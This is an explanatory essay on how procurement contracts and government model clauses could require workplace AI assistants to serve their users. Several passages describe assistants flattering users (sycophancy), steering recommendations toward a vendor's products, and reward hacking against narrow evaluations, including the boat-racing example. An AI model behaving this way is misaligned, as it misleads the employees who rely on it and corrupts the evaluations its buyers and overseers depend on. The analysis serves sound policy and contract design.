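# Using procurement contracts to require that workplace AI assistants serve their users

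## How workplace assistants are bought and where their behaviour is set

A workplace AI assistant is software that an organization buys to help its staff write, search, summarize or carry out tasks. It uses a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. Examples are Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini. The organization that signs the contract (the buyer) usually employs the people who work with the assistant (the users). The buyer pays a vendor, which may depend on a model trained by another company (the developer).

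Most buyers neither build the model nor see inside it, so they rely mainly on the purchase contract to specify how the assistant must behave. Most of the evidence on what a buyer can ask for comes from the standard clauses that governments publish, since private companies rarely publish their contracts. Whether a clause can make an assistant act on behalf of the employee using it depends first on who has promised what to whom, and on who can change the assistant's behaviour.

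### The chain of contracts

The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, gave the example of a company with 200 employees that sells a document analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The sale goes through a catalogue of contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, maintains for other agencies. The company rents the model inside its tool from an AI provider through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. It can accept or refuse the provider's click-through API terms but cannot negotiate them.

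The developer thus has a contract with the small company, and the small company has one with the government. Employment law and office policy govern the department's relationship with its staff. The department has no contract with the developer, and the employee has none with either company, apart from any terms of use shown at first login. A contract usually binds only its parties, so the department can hold the small company to its promises but has no claim against the developer. The employee cannot enforce those promises unless the contract or national law gives outsiders that right.

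The chain is shorter when an employer buys ChatGPT Enterprise directly from OpenAI, or Claude from Anthropic, because the vendor is also the developer. It is longer when a software integrator stands in between. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), also known as Memorandum M-26-04, sets out what federal agencies must require in their contracts for language models. Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, acknowledges in it that agencies commonly buy through intermediaries, and that when they buy from a reseller, the information and changes they can get depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

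### The layers of control

Five layers determine how an assistant behaves, and different parties control them.

The deepest level is training, which the developer controls. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer shapes its answers with examples, ratings and automated scoring. The model can pick up a habit of agreeing with people at this stage, which companies further down the chain can counteract but not reliably remove. A vendor that did not build the model may still fine-tune it, which means training it further on the vendor's own material.

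The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. The developer or vendor writes it, and the buyer may never see it. Filters are separate programs that block or alter certain requests and answers. Developers and vendors both install them, and some vendors let buyers adjust them.

The buyer controls the administrator settings, which determine which features staff can use, which files the assistant can open and how long records are kept. Many products also let the buyer add instructions, which Vought described as "additive" to the base model's system prompts. An employer can write "compare products without regard to who makes them", but this supplements the vendor's instructions rather than replacing them. If the two conflict, which one the assistant follows depends largely on how the developer trained the model.

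User settings come last and cover whatever the administrator has left open to the employee, such as the tone of answers or whether the assistant remembers earlier conversations. Government documents offer little at this level. M-26-04 directs agencies to request, at a minimum, instructional material for users and a way for them to send the vendor feedback on answers that violate the memorandum's principles. A general inbox is enough to meet the feedback requirement, which gives employees a way to complain but no control over the product. The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of American state and local agencies, asks vendors to fill in a form called the *FactSheet for AI Systems*. This form is somewhat more relevant to user settings, since vendors must describe all configuration options and default settings, and defaults matter because many people never change them.

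M-26-04 lists optional further questions that agencies can ask vendors, covering nearly all of these layers: training, system prompts, filters, the buyer's controls, and any controls added by a reseller. Agencies decide whether they need more than the minimum based on how they plan to use the model.

The layers also change after the contract begins. A developer can replace the model, or a vendor can rewrite the system prompt, while the buyer keeps paying for a product with the same name. According to Will (2026), in the FedScoop report *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA's standard clause for AI purchases (552.239-7001) gives the contractor seven calendar days to tell the government of a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes answers worse or less truthful. An update that led the assistant to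 recommend the vendor's other products more often would have to be reported under this clause only if someone could show that it amounted to bias or made answers less truthful.

### Three conflicts over whom the assistant serves

When an employee wants a summary of a long document, the vendor, the employer and the employee all want the summary to be good. "Serving the user" needs a definition only for cases where their interests differ.

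One conflict is between the vendor's interests and the user's. If an employee asks which program to use for a customer survey and the vendor sells one, a system prompt that favours the vendor's program earns the vendor money and may leave the employee with a worse tool. The assistant serves the user if it gives the same answer it would give if the vendor had nothing to sell. The employer shares the employee's interest here, because it pays for the worse tool. M-26-04 contains a similar principle that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The principle does not mention hidden commercial steering, which works in the same way.

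A second conflict is between the employer and the user. An assistant that staff use all day accumulates their drafts, mistakes and questions about sick leave or other jobs. An employer may want reports on this, and employees usually will not. The employer may reasonably confine the assistant to work tasks or keep records that the law requires, but an assistant that serves its users should not gather evidence against them without their knowledge. Procurement is poorly suited to resolving this conflict because the employer would have to ask for a protection that restrains the employer itself. The GSA clause, for instance, has a special category for records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. The law firm Wiley set out the definition in its alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The category protects the employer's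 confidential information from outsiders, but the definition does not address keeping an employee's information confidential from the employer.

The remaining conflict is between what the user wants to hear and what is good for them. An assistant may praise a weak draft, or accept a wrong figure because the employee seems sure of it. Researchers call this sycophancy. People often rate such answers highly, so training on their ratings can make assistants more sycophantic. A contract that measured service by user satisfaction would also reward sycophancy. The assistant serves the user here if it gives the answer they would want on reflection, knowing the relevant facts. That standard is harder to apply than the other two. Someone who asks for encouragement before a presentation may really want it, and an assistant that overrides the request also fails the user.

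The GSA clause covers part of this problem. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model so that it puts accuracy and objectivity first, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. As Will quoted it, however, the requirement applies to requests for "factual information or analysis", so it plainly covers the wrong figure, but it is much less clear whether it covers a verdict on the quality of a draft.

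### How a clause works

To change a vendor's conduct, a contract clause needs a duty, a way to check whether the vendor has met it, and a consequence if it has not. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) contain all three in a form that public bodies can attach to their contracts.

The supplier must ensure that the system meets the listed requirements from delivery until the agreement ends, and it breaches the agreement if the system falls short, whatever its intentions. The GSA wording on accuracy requires only "reasonable efforts", so a supplier that made such efforts and still delivered a sycophantic assistant may have met its obligation.

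The supplier must hand over, on request, all information needed to show compliance. The buyer may also audit the supplier once per calendar year or in connection with any substantial modification of the system, and the supplier must then make staff available for interviews and give access to its premises. The buyer pays for the auditor and owes the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, but does not owe that fee if the audit finds a breach.

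The buyer records its findings in a report and sets a reasonable deadline for repairs. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The main agreement and national law determine whether default leads to damages, withheld payment or termination, because the model clauses are only a schedule to that agreement.

American federal contracts handle remedies differently. A buyer ordinarily cannot end a contract over a trivial breach, so Vought told agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The label supports termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The GSA clause also lets the government suspend use of the model at any time, without first proving a breach. According to Will, if the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected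 order.

These terms bind the company that signed the contract. To bind its suppliers too, a buyer needs a flowdown, which requires the contractor to impose the same terms on them. In GSA's June 2026 draft, this duty covered the whole supply chain, including developers and service providers with no part in the government's contract, as the lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The final version is narrower, covering only subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI, and it defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data. A developer that licenses its model to a cloud company and never receives the data would seem to fall outside this definition, even though it controls the training. The contractor remains responsible for the clause and must use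 best efforts in vetting its subcontractors, but vetting does not give the buyer a commitment from the company that trained the model.

The European model clauses contain no flowdown provision. They place duties on the supplier, which must make its own arrangements to get what it needs from the developer.

A single purchase may involve an order form, the buyer's clauses, the vendor's terms of service and an acceptable use policy, and these can contradict one another. An order-of-precedence provision determines which document prevails. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the GSA clause overrides conflicting contractor policies and commercial terms, including those that a user accepts by clicking a button or merely visiting a website. The European clauses have no such ranking, so a buyer who attaches them must write one into the main agreement. Even a strong precedence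 rule applies only within one contract, so it cannot change the click-through agreement between the small company in Baker Botts' example and its AI provider. That company would have one set of terms with the government and another with its supplier, and it would bear the risk of any gap between them.

### The instruments

The European texts grew out of Amsterdam's procurement conditions for algorithmic systems. The city began drafting these in late 2019, according to *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, a page about the project. A version on the Dutch public tender platform, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT*, supplements the general terms on which Dutch municipalities buy IT and is still labelled "concept" (draft). Because the conditions assumed Dutch law, the drafters reworked them for use across Europe, as Prinsen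 and Naves (2023) described in *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*. The network of public buyers behind the European clauses shared a first version in April 2023, according to the European Commission's *EU model contractual AI clauses* page, and published an updated one on 29 September 2023. A further revision was published on 5 March 2025, as Inside Privacy reported in *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. It comes with a light version for systems outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category, according to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page. The light version would ordinarily be the relevant one for an assistant that only drafts and searches.

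American local governments developed their templates after vendors were reluctant to answer questions about privacy and data use. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page, the GovAI Coalition began with a meeting of about 50 agencies in November 2023 and released its first templates, including the FactSheet, on 13 March 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that the release also included standard contractual clauses. In its own guide, the coalition lists a Vendor Agreement template beside the FactSheet and invites agencies to borrow and edit both.

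| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Whom it binds | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | US Office of Management and Budget | 11 December 2025 | Federal agencies, except for national security systems; vendors only through their contracts | Mandatory guidance; lapses after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | US General Services Administration | In effect since 19 October 2026 | Contractors whose contracts contain it; subcontractors through flowdown | Class deviation: agency policy until GSA rescinds it or completes formal rulemaking |
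| EU model clauses | Community of Practice on the Procurement of AI, with European Commission support | First shared April 2023; updated versions published 29 September 2023 and 5 March 2025 | A public body and its supplier, once their contract includes the clauses | Voluntary template; not an official Commission position |
| Amsterdam's clauses | City of Amsterdam | Drafting began in late 2019 | Suppliers whose contracts include them | Standard conditions for Dutch contracts; no force of their own |
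| FactSheet | GovAI Coalition | 13 March 2024 | Nobody by itself; an agency may require vendors to complete it | Voluntary disclosure form |
| Vendor Agreement | GovAI Coalition | Standard contractual clauses released March 2024 | An agency and a vendor that sign it | Voluntary contract template |

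## The view that buyers can write the user's interest into the contract

Several legal scholars and public officials hold that buying an AI system gives an organization power over how it behaves. Most of them had in mind government decision tools, such as software that rates teachers or flags suspected fraud, rather than assistants that draft emails. Much of their reasoning still applies to assistants, because someone has to set the goals for either kind of system, and a buyer who takes no part in that decision leaves it to the vendor.

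### Design decisions as policy

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) uses cases to show how choices that look technical settle policy questions. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores from accepting food stamps because a fraud-detection system had flagged their sales. The supposed signs of fraud included large purchases minutes apart and payments in even dollar amounts. The stores served East African Muslim families. Women from these families often shopped in groups of two or three, bought halal meat in bulk because many lacked transport, and ordered it by the dollar rather than by the pound. The system's design rested on the assumption that fraud looks the same in every community. Mulligan and Bamberger regard the choice between one model for everybody and several for different groups as a policy decision.

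The choice of what to measure is a policy decision too. Designers of tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend cannot observe every crime, so they count new arrests instead. Police arrest people in some communities more often than in others for the same conduct, and the tool reproduces the difference. Developers of workplace assistants likewise cannot directly observe whether an answer helped the employee, so they may train on ratings or continued use instead. The employer usually has no say in choosing those measures.

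Public buyers have often known very little about such choices. Mulligan and Bamberger drew on a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied both the algorithm and details of its development. Most did not even have a record of what problem the model should solve or how to measure its success. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits the job-matching service that Barcelona's city council runs on a commercial platform. The audit covered five years and about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies, but the vendor gave neither the service nor the auditors access to the platform's ranking method.

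Mulligan and Bamberger's proposals go well beyond better contracts. They criticized a "procurement mindset" in which agencies buy these systems much as they buy other goods, under rules focused on price and fair competition. They wanted agencies to treat important design choices as policymaking, with expert reasoning and public participation. They also recommended "contestable design", in which systems expose the values built into them and let people intervene as the systems change. In a workplace assistant, this might mean showing employees what the assistant favours and letting them change it. Their work therefore supports only part of the case for contracts, because although values enter through the purchase, an ordinary purchasing department may be the wrong body to choose them.

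### The case for purchasing power

Coglianese and Lampmann were more confident about contracts in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (2021). Their argument has four steps when combined with those of David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, and the officials behind the GovAI Coalition.

**The buyer decides before deployment.** Vendors have more reason to answer a buyer's questions before the contract is signed than after. In The Regulatory Review's *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI* (2022), Rubenstein divided a purchase into four phases. During planning, the agency assesses the system's risks. In the solicitation, it turns those risks into questions for bidders, such as how their development practices make an audit possible. Federal rules then require it to evaluate bids using only the criteria announced in the solicitation. During performance,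 it can rely only on the rights it secured earlier. A federal agency that wants an assistant free of commercial steering must therefore say so before it sees any bids. Private employers aren't bound by this rule, but they also bargain best before they sign.

Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, show why the terms of early contracts matter. In a 2023 dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts, the average contract ran for seven years. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency hired a company to build a system that included automated fraud detection, and over the next two years the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. Neither that contract nor the one for the system's replacement had meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits. Kim and Kesari believe such clauses could have exposed the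 93% false-positive rate before it did so much damage. That is plausible, but an audit clause would have helped only if the agency had used it.

This step also assumes that the organization makes a purchase. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that staff could acquire free or cheap AI tools without the usual checks, because many purchasing rules apply only above a certain cost. An employee who uses a free chatbot at work gets the developer's public terms, whatever terms the employer has negotiated for its official assistant.

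**The buyer needs no new law.** Coglianese and Lampmann described contracting as "highly actionable and adaptable". A procurement officer can add a clause today, fit it to a particular use and revise it in the next contract. Legislation tends to be harder to tailor. In 2017 a member of New York's city council proposed requiring every vendor that built an algorithm for the city to publish its source code. Companies objected, and the mayor's office warned that such a rule would stop firms from doing business with the city. The city eventually set up a task force instead. Coglianese and Lampmann wrote about governments but noted that many of the same issues arise when private firms buy AI services.

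Kim and Kesari see procurement contracts as an underused policy lever. They base this on a classification of 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, which found that 77% were standard boilerplate. Provisions on transparency, such as audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3%, cybersecurity 3.0%, and fairness and accountability 2.4%. However, a count of signed clauses cannot show how often buyers asked for more and vendors refused.

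**The buyer can ask for more than the law requires.** Governments have long used purchasing to pursue social goals, for example by favouring businesses owned by women. Rubenstein suggested that an agency could similarly refuse to consider vendors that do not allow independent audits or do not waive trade secrecy in certain settings. Coglianese and Lampmann wanted vendors to disclose enough to show what the algorithm's goal is, that it works correctly towards that goal, and that people are using it as intended.

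Coglianese and Lampmann illustrated the need with a case from Houston, where a school district relied on a private firm's algorithm when deciding whether to dismiss teachers for poor performance. The teachers' union sued. The district could not explain the scores because the firm claimed trade secret protection, and the court allowed the case to go to a jury. Coglianese and Lampmann argued that an algorithm's goal should never count as a trade secret, since the government describes it in the request for proposals and it does not result from the firm's business judgment. They conceded in a footnote that the full mathematical function may have proprietary parts.

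That argument is weaker for workplace assistants. Coglianese and Lampmann focused on custom tools, for which the buyer names the goal and the vendor builds to it. An assistant's developer set its training goals before the sale, and those goals may well reflect business judgment. A buyer can still make disclosure a condition of the sale, but it cannot claim to have supplied the goals. Rubenstein acknowledged the related problem that the government gets much narrower data rights when it buys commercial off-the-shelf AI.

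Two of Coglianese and Lampmann's other proposals suit assistants better. A contract could forbid vendors from keeping personal information for other business purposes, even after removing names. It could also forbid them from programming algorithms to make unnecessary forecasts about people's personal characteristics. In an office, the second clause could stop a vendor from using an employee's questions to infer whether they are pregnant, ill or about to resign.

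**The standard can spread to other customers.** A vendor that has changed its practices for one large buyer may find it easier to do the same for all its customers. The Regulatory Review's *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022) said government contracts had nudged private companies towards higher standards in data encryption and energy-efficient building. Coglianese and Lampmann cited research by Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel on LEED, a voluntary standard for energy-efficient buildings. In Californian cities that required LEED for public construction, a larger share of private construction met the standard, and compliance reportedly rose in neighbouring towns too.

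LEED was a single recognized standard that builders could adopt one building at a time. For AI, by contrast, Coglianese and Lampmann pointed to a list of more than 150 sets of voluntary standards and principles, so buyers who all demand "responsible AI" may be asking for different things.

When a vendor withholds information, a single agency can do little except reject the bid. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes an agency comparing bids for translation software when one vendor refused to reveal its accuracy score, calling it proprietary. Doty works on AI for San José, the city that founded the GovAI Coalition. The coalition tries to solve this problem by giving many agencies the same documents. Its drafting group said it wanted standard clauses to give agencies "more teeth" on AI. By August 2025 the coalition counted over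 850 member agencies (GovAI Coalition, 2025), and Kim and Kesari put the number at 900 in June 2026. Vendors may not sit on its procurement committee.

More than four-fifths of the state AI contracts in the 2023 dataset came through a cooperative purchasing program in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. Any clause in such a contract, good or bad, could reach dozens of governments.

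Polsky and Doty expected common standards to succeed partly because "firms cannot sell different products to different jurisdictions". This is only half true of assistants, because a vendor can cheaply give one customer its own settings or system prompt without extending the same concession to others. Retraining a model is expensive and usually affects every customer. A buyer who won a change in training would help many other users, but that wider effect also makes the developer less likely to agree to the change for one contract.

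### What the drafters have written

The existing templates differ most in how specific their duties are. Amsterdam's conditions, the model for the EU clauses, distinguish three kinds of openness: how the system works technically, what choices and data went into it, and why it produced a given result for a particular person. The Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) dates the Amsterdam text to 2018, but according to the project's own page, drafting began in late 2019.

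According to the article list on datenrecht.ch, Article 6 of the EU text covers the system's transparency. Article 14, on explaining individual decisions, is optional, so a buyer has to choose to include it. The European Commission describes the light version as customizable to specific needs. Baker McKenzie's comparison of the 2023 light and full versions found that both covered risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, though the full version went further. A buyer of an ordinary assistant can therefore use the light version and still cover these subjects.

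The GovAI clauses rely on the coalition's disclosure form, the FactSheet. Polsky and Doty reported that vendors must complete it and keep it accurate, explain how the system generates its outputs, and demonstrate that they manage bias effectively. This makes a voluntary form a contractual duty, so a vendor that lets its answers go out of date breaches the contract. The benefit depends on how much the form reveals, and *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that completed FactSheets often lacked the detail agencies needed.

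Australia published version 2.0 of its model AI clauses on 17 March 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia's model clauses provide framework for AI procurement*. Their wording is the broadest of all. The seller must ensure that the system "is developed and will operate on an ethically sound basis" and does not undermine public confidence in the government, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*. An assistant that secretly favoured its maker's products might breach that duty. But a seller could reply that promoting its own products is normal business, and the buyer would have to win an argument about ethics before it could enforce the contract. A plain ban on undisclosed commercial steering would be easier to apply.

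The EU clauses have a separate article on keeping records. The Australian clauses require sellers to keep records on training data, discrimination assessments and human oversight, according to Johnson Winter Slattery (2025). Australia also has clauses for suppliers that use AI while delivering another service. According to Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses*, these suppliers must hand over their records on request, but only while they are still using AI for that service. A buyer who discovers a problem after the supplier has stopped using AI would need this duty to last longer.

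Like the drafters of the EU clauses, Coglianese and Lampmann favoured regular audits, which they wanted to cover ethical questions as well as statistics. They acknowledged that vendors may treat audits as a formality, and that auditors paid by the audited company have a reason to be lenient. The European arrangement avoids the second problem because the buyer pays. Rubenstein would go further and require a vendor to accept independent auditing before it wins the contract, so that a buyer could reject a poor assistant instead of trying to repair it later. The GovAI Coalition's drafting group listed auditing and ongoing monitoring as separate requirements, which makes sense for a product that can change between audits.

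The Australian text has the most practical remedy. It requires sellers to include a "circuit breaker" that lets someone interrupt or stop the system immediately, which an agency can use without first proving a breach. Sellers must also notify the buyer if the system harms people or property or breaks the law. The EU clauses leave matters such as damages to the main agreement, and Sanchez-Graells complained in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the official commentary gives little help with fitting the two documents together. Kim and Kesari prefer shorter contracts and a simple rule at the end of each, "no test, no renewal". The vendor then has to show good performance to keep the business, so the buyer doesn't have to prove bad performance to end it, as it would under an ordinary breach clause.

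IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from the engineering society IEEE, guides buyers rather than listing duties for vendors. Kim and Kesari described it as a framework for defining the problem, soliciting bids, evaluating vendors and monitoring the contract. They proposed that a group of state officials adapt it into model clauses, which they thought possible within 12 months.

California has worked mainly through executive action. In 2023 its governor ordered officials to write guidelines for buying AI, and rules on purchasing generative AI followed, according to Kim and Kesari. Polsky and Doty hoped that California's purchasing power would turn its requirements into national or even global standards. The contracts that Kim and Kesari counted suggest that the requirements have not yet become standards, although some of those contracts may be older than the rules.

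### Rewording the clauses for an assistant

Amsterdam's conditions, the full EU version and most of Coglianese and Lampmann's proposals suit systems that sort or score people or make decisions about them. The closest match for a workplace assistant is in the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template*, an Australian government contract for AI that the seller provides as a cloud service. One of its listed uses is commercial off-the-shelf systems. For these, the template makes the buyer responsible for refining the system and monitoring those refinements. An employer that adds its own instructions to an assistant would therefore be responsible for their effects.

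Some purchases may not need special clauses. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* considered a tool that generates marketing content without personal data, where the worst outcome is a weak campaign, and concluded that most of the EU clauses would be irrelevant or redundant. The clauses make more sense for a system that collects personal information and builds profiles of behaviour. An assistant that can read an employee's mail and remember past conversations is much closer to that kind of system. If the employer also uses it to screen job applicants, it may fall into the high-risk category of the EU AI Act, and the full version of the clauses would then be the natural choice.

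The most important change is to the definition of "Intended Purpose", which the EU clauses rely on. They treat other foreseeable uses as misuse. An early draft, the Public Buyers Community's *Proposal for standard contractual clauses* (2023), based the definition on an annex to the contract and on the supplier's instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. A fraud detector's purpose fits in one sentence, but "helping staff with office work" would cover almost anything an assistant does and would not specify whom it serves. The buyer could instead write in the annex that the assistant's purpose is to help the employee complete work tasks accurately, and that increasing use of the product or sales of the supplier's other products is not part of that purpose. The reference to sales materials is also useful, because a supplier that advertises an assistant as working for the employee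 has helped to define its purpose.

Several other duties need similar changes.

| Existing duty | Why it fits an assistant poorly | Possible wording for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Manage bias | It mainly concerns unfair treatment of groups of people, not favouritism towards products | Recommendations must not depend on whether the supplier or its partners profit from them |
| Explain individual decisions | A summary or draft is usually not a decision about a person | On request, the supplier must tell the user which standing instructions and sources shaped an answer |
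| Keep records | Records of use contain the employee's own words | The buyer and supplier may use conversation records to test the assistant but not to assess the employee, unless the law requires it |
| Update the FactSheet after retraining | A new system prompt or default can change behaviour without retraining | The supplier must give notice of changes to the model, system prompt, filters or defaults that affect recommendations |
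| Provide a circuit breaker | An administrator's switch may stop the whole product, but the employee may need to stop a single action | The user must be able to stop any action in progress and turn off memory and unprompted suggestions |

Vendors may resist some of these terms. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises buyers to know what vendors can feasibly promise on transparency and accuracy, since unrealistic demands can prolong or wreck negotiations. For example, a supplier that rents its model may be unable to explain the developer's instructions, but it could still disclose those it wrote.

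A duty not to flatter the user is harder to draft. A clause requiring "honest feedback" would leave both sides arguing over what honesty requires. A buyer could specify a paired test instead. The tester would submit the same report many times, half the time as the user's own work and half as a colleague's, and the contract would limit how far the average assessments may differ. The same method works for commercial steering. The tester would ask for the best survey tool for a given task, first with the vendor's product among the options and then with an otherwise identical product under another company's name. The supplier would then have a measurable target, but only for the situations the buyer thought to include.

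## The view that contracts cannot secure what buyers cannot specify or check

Sceptics of procurement think gaps like those in a paired test are normal in contracts rather than a drafting problem. They add that rewarding the qualities a buyer can measure may reduce the ones it can't, and that few buyers have the skill or bargaining power to check what they have bought.

### Why every contract has gaps

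Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each party must do, and what each receives, in every possible circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver peas on a certain day for a certain price. The promise is incomplete, although it looks complete, because neither party means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

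Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody foresaw the situation, and others because drafting a term would cost more than it is worth. A more important cause for assistants is that parties omit terms when no court could verify the relevant facts at reasonable cost. A duty to give "the answer that the employee would want on reflection" is one such term. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, because pointing out an omission may reveal information that weakens their own position. A vendor that knows its assistant's training rewarded frequent use has little reason to propose a clause on the subject.

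Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argued that AI training has the same problem. A developer trains a system with a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, and the scores never fully match what people want. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. Developers fail to foresee situations, just as contract drafters do, and they have goals that no known technique can turn into a score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

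The buyer of an assistant therefore depends on two incomplete specifications: the contract with the vendor, and the scores and examples the developer used to train the model. Even a perfectly drafted clause on candour would not change the assistant's behaviour until the developer trained the model to follow it, and the buyer cannot see how well that training reflects the clause.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. If a worker paid for each box carried across a room finds a vase in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases. Breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought any robust solution would need AI that can work out which actions a community would condemn, and count that against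 those actions when choosing what to do.

Today's language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and recognize many such norms without specific instructions, so the robot is a poor comparison. But a model can recognize that a draft is weak and still praise it if its training rewarded praise. The law is unlikely to help much either, because courts can fill gaps in a contract by looking at settled practice, and there is little settled practice yet on how frank a workplace assistant should be.

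When a contract doesn't cover a decision, someone still has to make it. One result in the economics of incomplete contracts is that the authority to decide should go to the party whose unverifiable decisions most affect the value the two sides create together. For an assistant, that party is usually the developer, which already has the authority because it controls the training. However, the result assumes that whoever decides also receives the gains from deciding well. A developer does not suffer the consequences when an employee acts on a flattering answer, and it may even gain if the employee returns for more such answers.

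### Paying for accuracy and losing candour

Buyers might respond by writing duties for the qualities they can measure and hoping the others turn out well. The standard objection comes from Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Earlier economic models dealt with how to make somebody work harder at one task, but Holmström and Milgrom studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They began with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

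Holmström and Milgrom also gave an example closer to procurement. Contracts for commercial buildings often include a bonus for finishing on time, but contracts for remodelling a home rarely do, although delays are common and very disruptive. They argued that this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor the quality of the work, while a homeowner also wants things that are hard to measure, such as attention to detail and helpful advice. They proved that if the unmeasured part is essential, and the contractor would do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus.

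The same reasoning applies to a vendor that is paid for accurate answers but not for candour, which here means telling an employee when a draft is weak or the evidence is thin. Suppose that for a flat fee the vendor will spend ten weeks improving the buyer's assistant and does not mind how it divides them between accuracy and candour. The assistant's value to the buyer equals the weeks spent on accuracy multiplied by the weeks spent on candour, so an assistant lacking either is worthless. With a bonus, the vendor will work twelve weeks instead of ten.

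| How the buyer pays | Weeks on accuracy | Weeks on candour | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, with an equal split agreed | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Bonus for accuracy only | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal bonuses for both, with an equal split agreed | 6 | 6 | 36 |

If the buyer pays a bonus only for accuracy, the vendor works harder but the buyer gets nothing of value, because a week spent on candour earns no bonus. Equal bonuses for accuracy and candour give the best result, but the buyer can offer them only if it can measure candour. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) explained that when two essential tasks compete fully for the same time, their rewards must be equally strong, and both must be weaker if one task is poorly measured. If that task cannot be measured at all, the best reward for either task is zero.

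Contract renewal can serve as the reward instead of a cash bonus, as in the "no test, no renewal" rule that Kim and Kesari proposed for state contracts. If the test covers only accuracy, the vendor has the same reason to neglect candour as it would with a cash bonus for accuracy.

The example is extreme because it assumes that the two tasks compete completely. Holmström and Milgrom also gave a formula for the general case in which one task cannot be measured. The best reward for the measured task is then proportional to

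B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the buyer of a little more accuracy and a little more candour. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra work on accuracy raises the vendor's cost of further work on candour, and C₂₂ is the amount by which extra work on candour raises that same cost. The buyer should reward accuracy less if the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive) and more if they help each other (C₁₂ is negative).

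Much therefore depends on whether accuracy and candour compete in practice, which probably varies with the kind of candour. Teaching a model to state its uncertainty correctly may well improve both, but work on factual accuracy seems less likely to make an assistant tell a manager that a proposal is badly argued. The sceptics' case is strongest for this kind of candour.

A vendor may also raise its score on a measure without improving the product. Holmström's example was Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales daily. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts that customers didn't know about. The accounts made the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and damaged its reputation. A vendor facing an accuracy test could similarly train its model on questions like those in the test, raising the score without helping employees much.

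Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the theory to the model itself. They proved that, under a few general assumptions, an AI system optimized against an evaluation puts too little effort into qualities that the evaluation leaves out. The shortfall depends on how far the system's behaviour follows its score rather than what the developer wants. Suppose the score and the developer's aims influence the system equally, the developer values accuracy and candour equally, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it. The best split of ten units of effort is then five and five. If the score covers only accuracy, and weights it as the developer does, their formula gives eight units to accuracy and two to candour. Total value falls by about 5%, but candour falls by 37%. A buyer who looked only at overall quality could easily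 miss the change.

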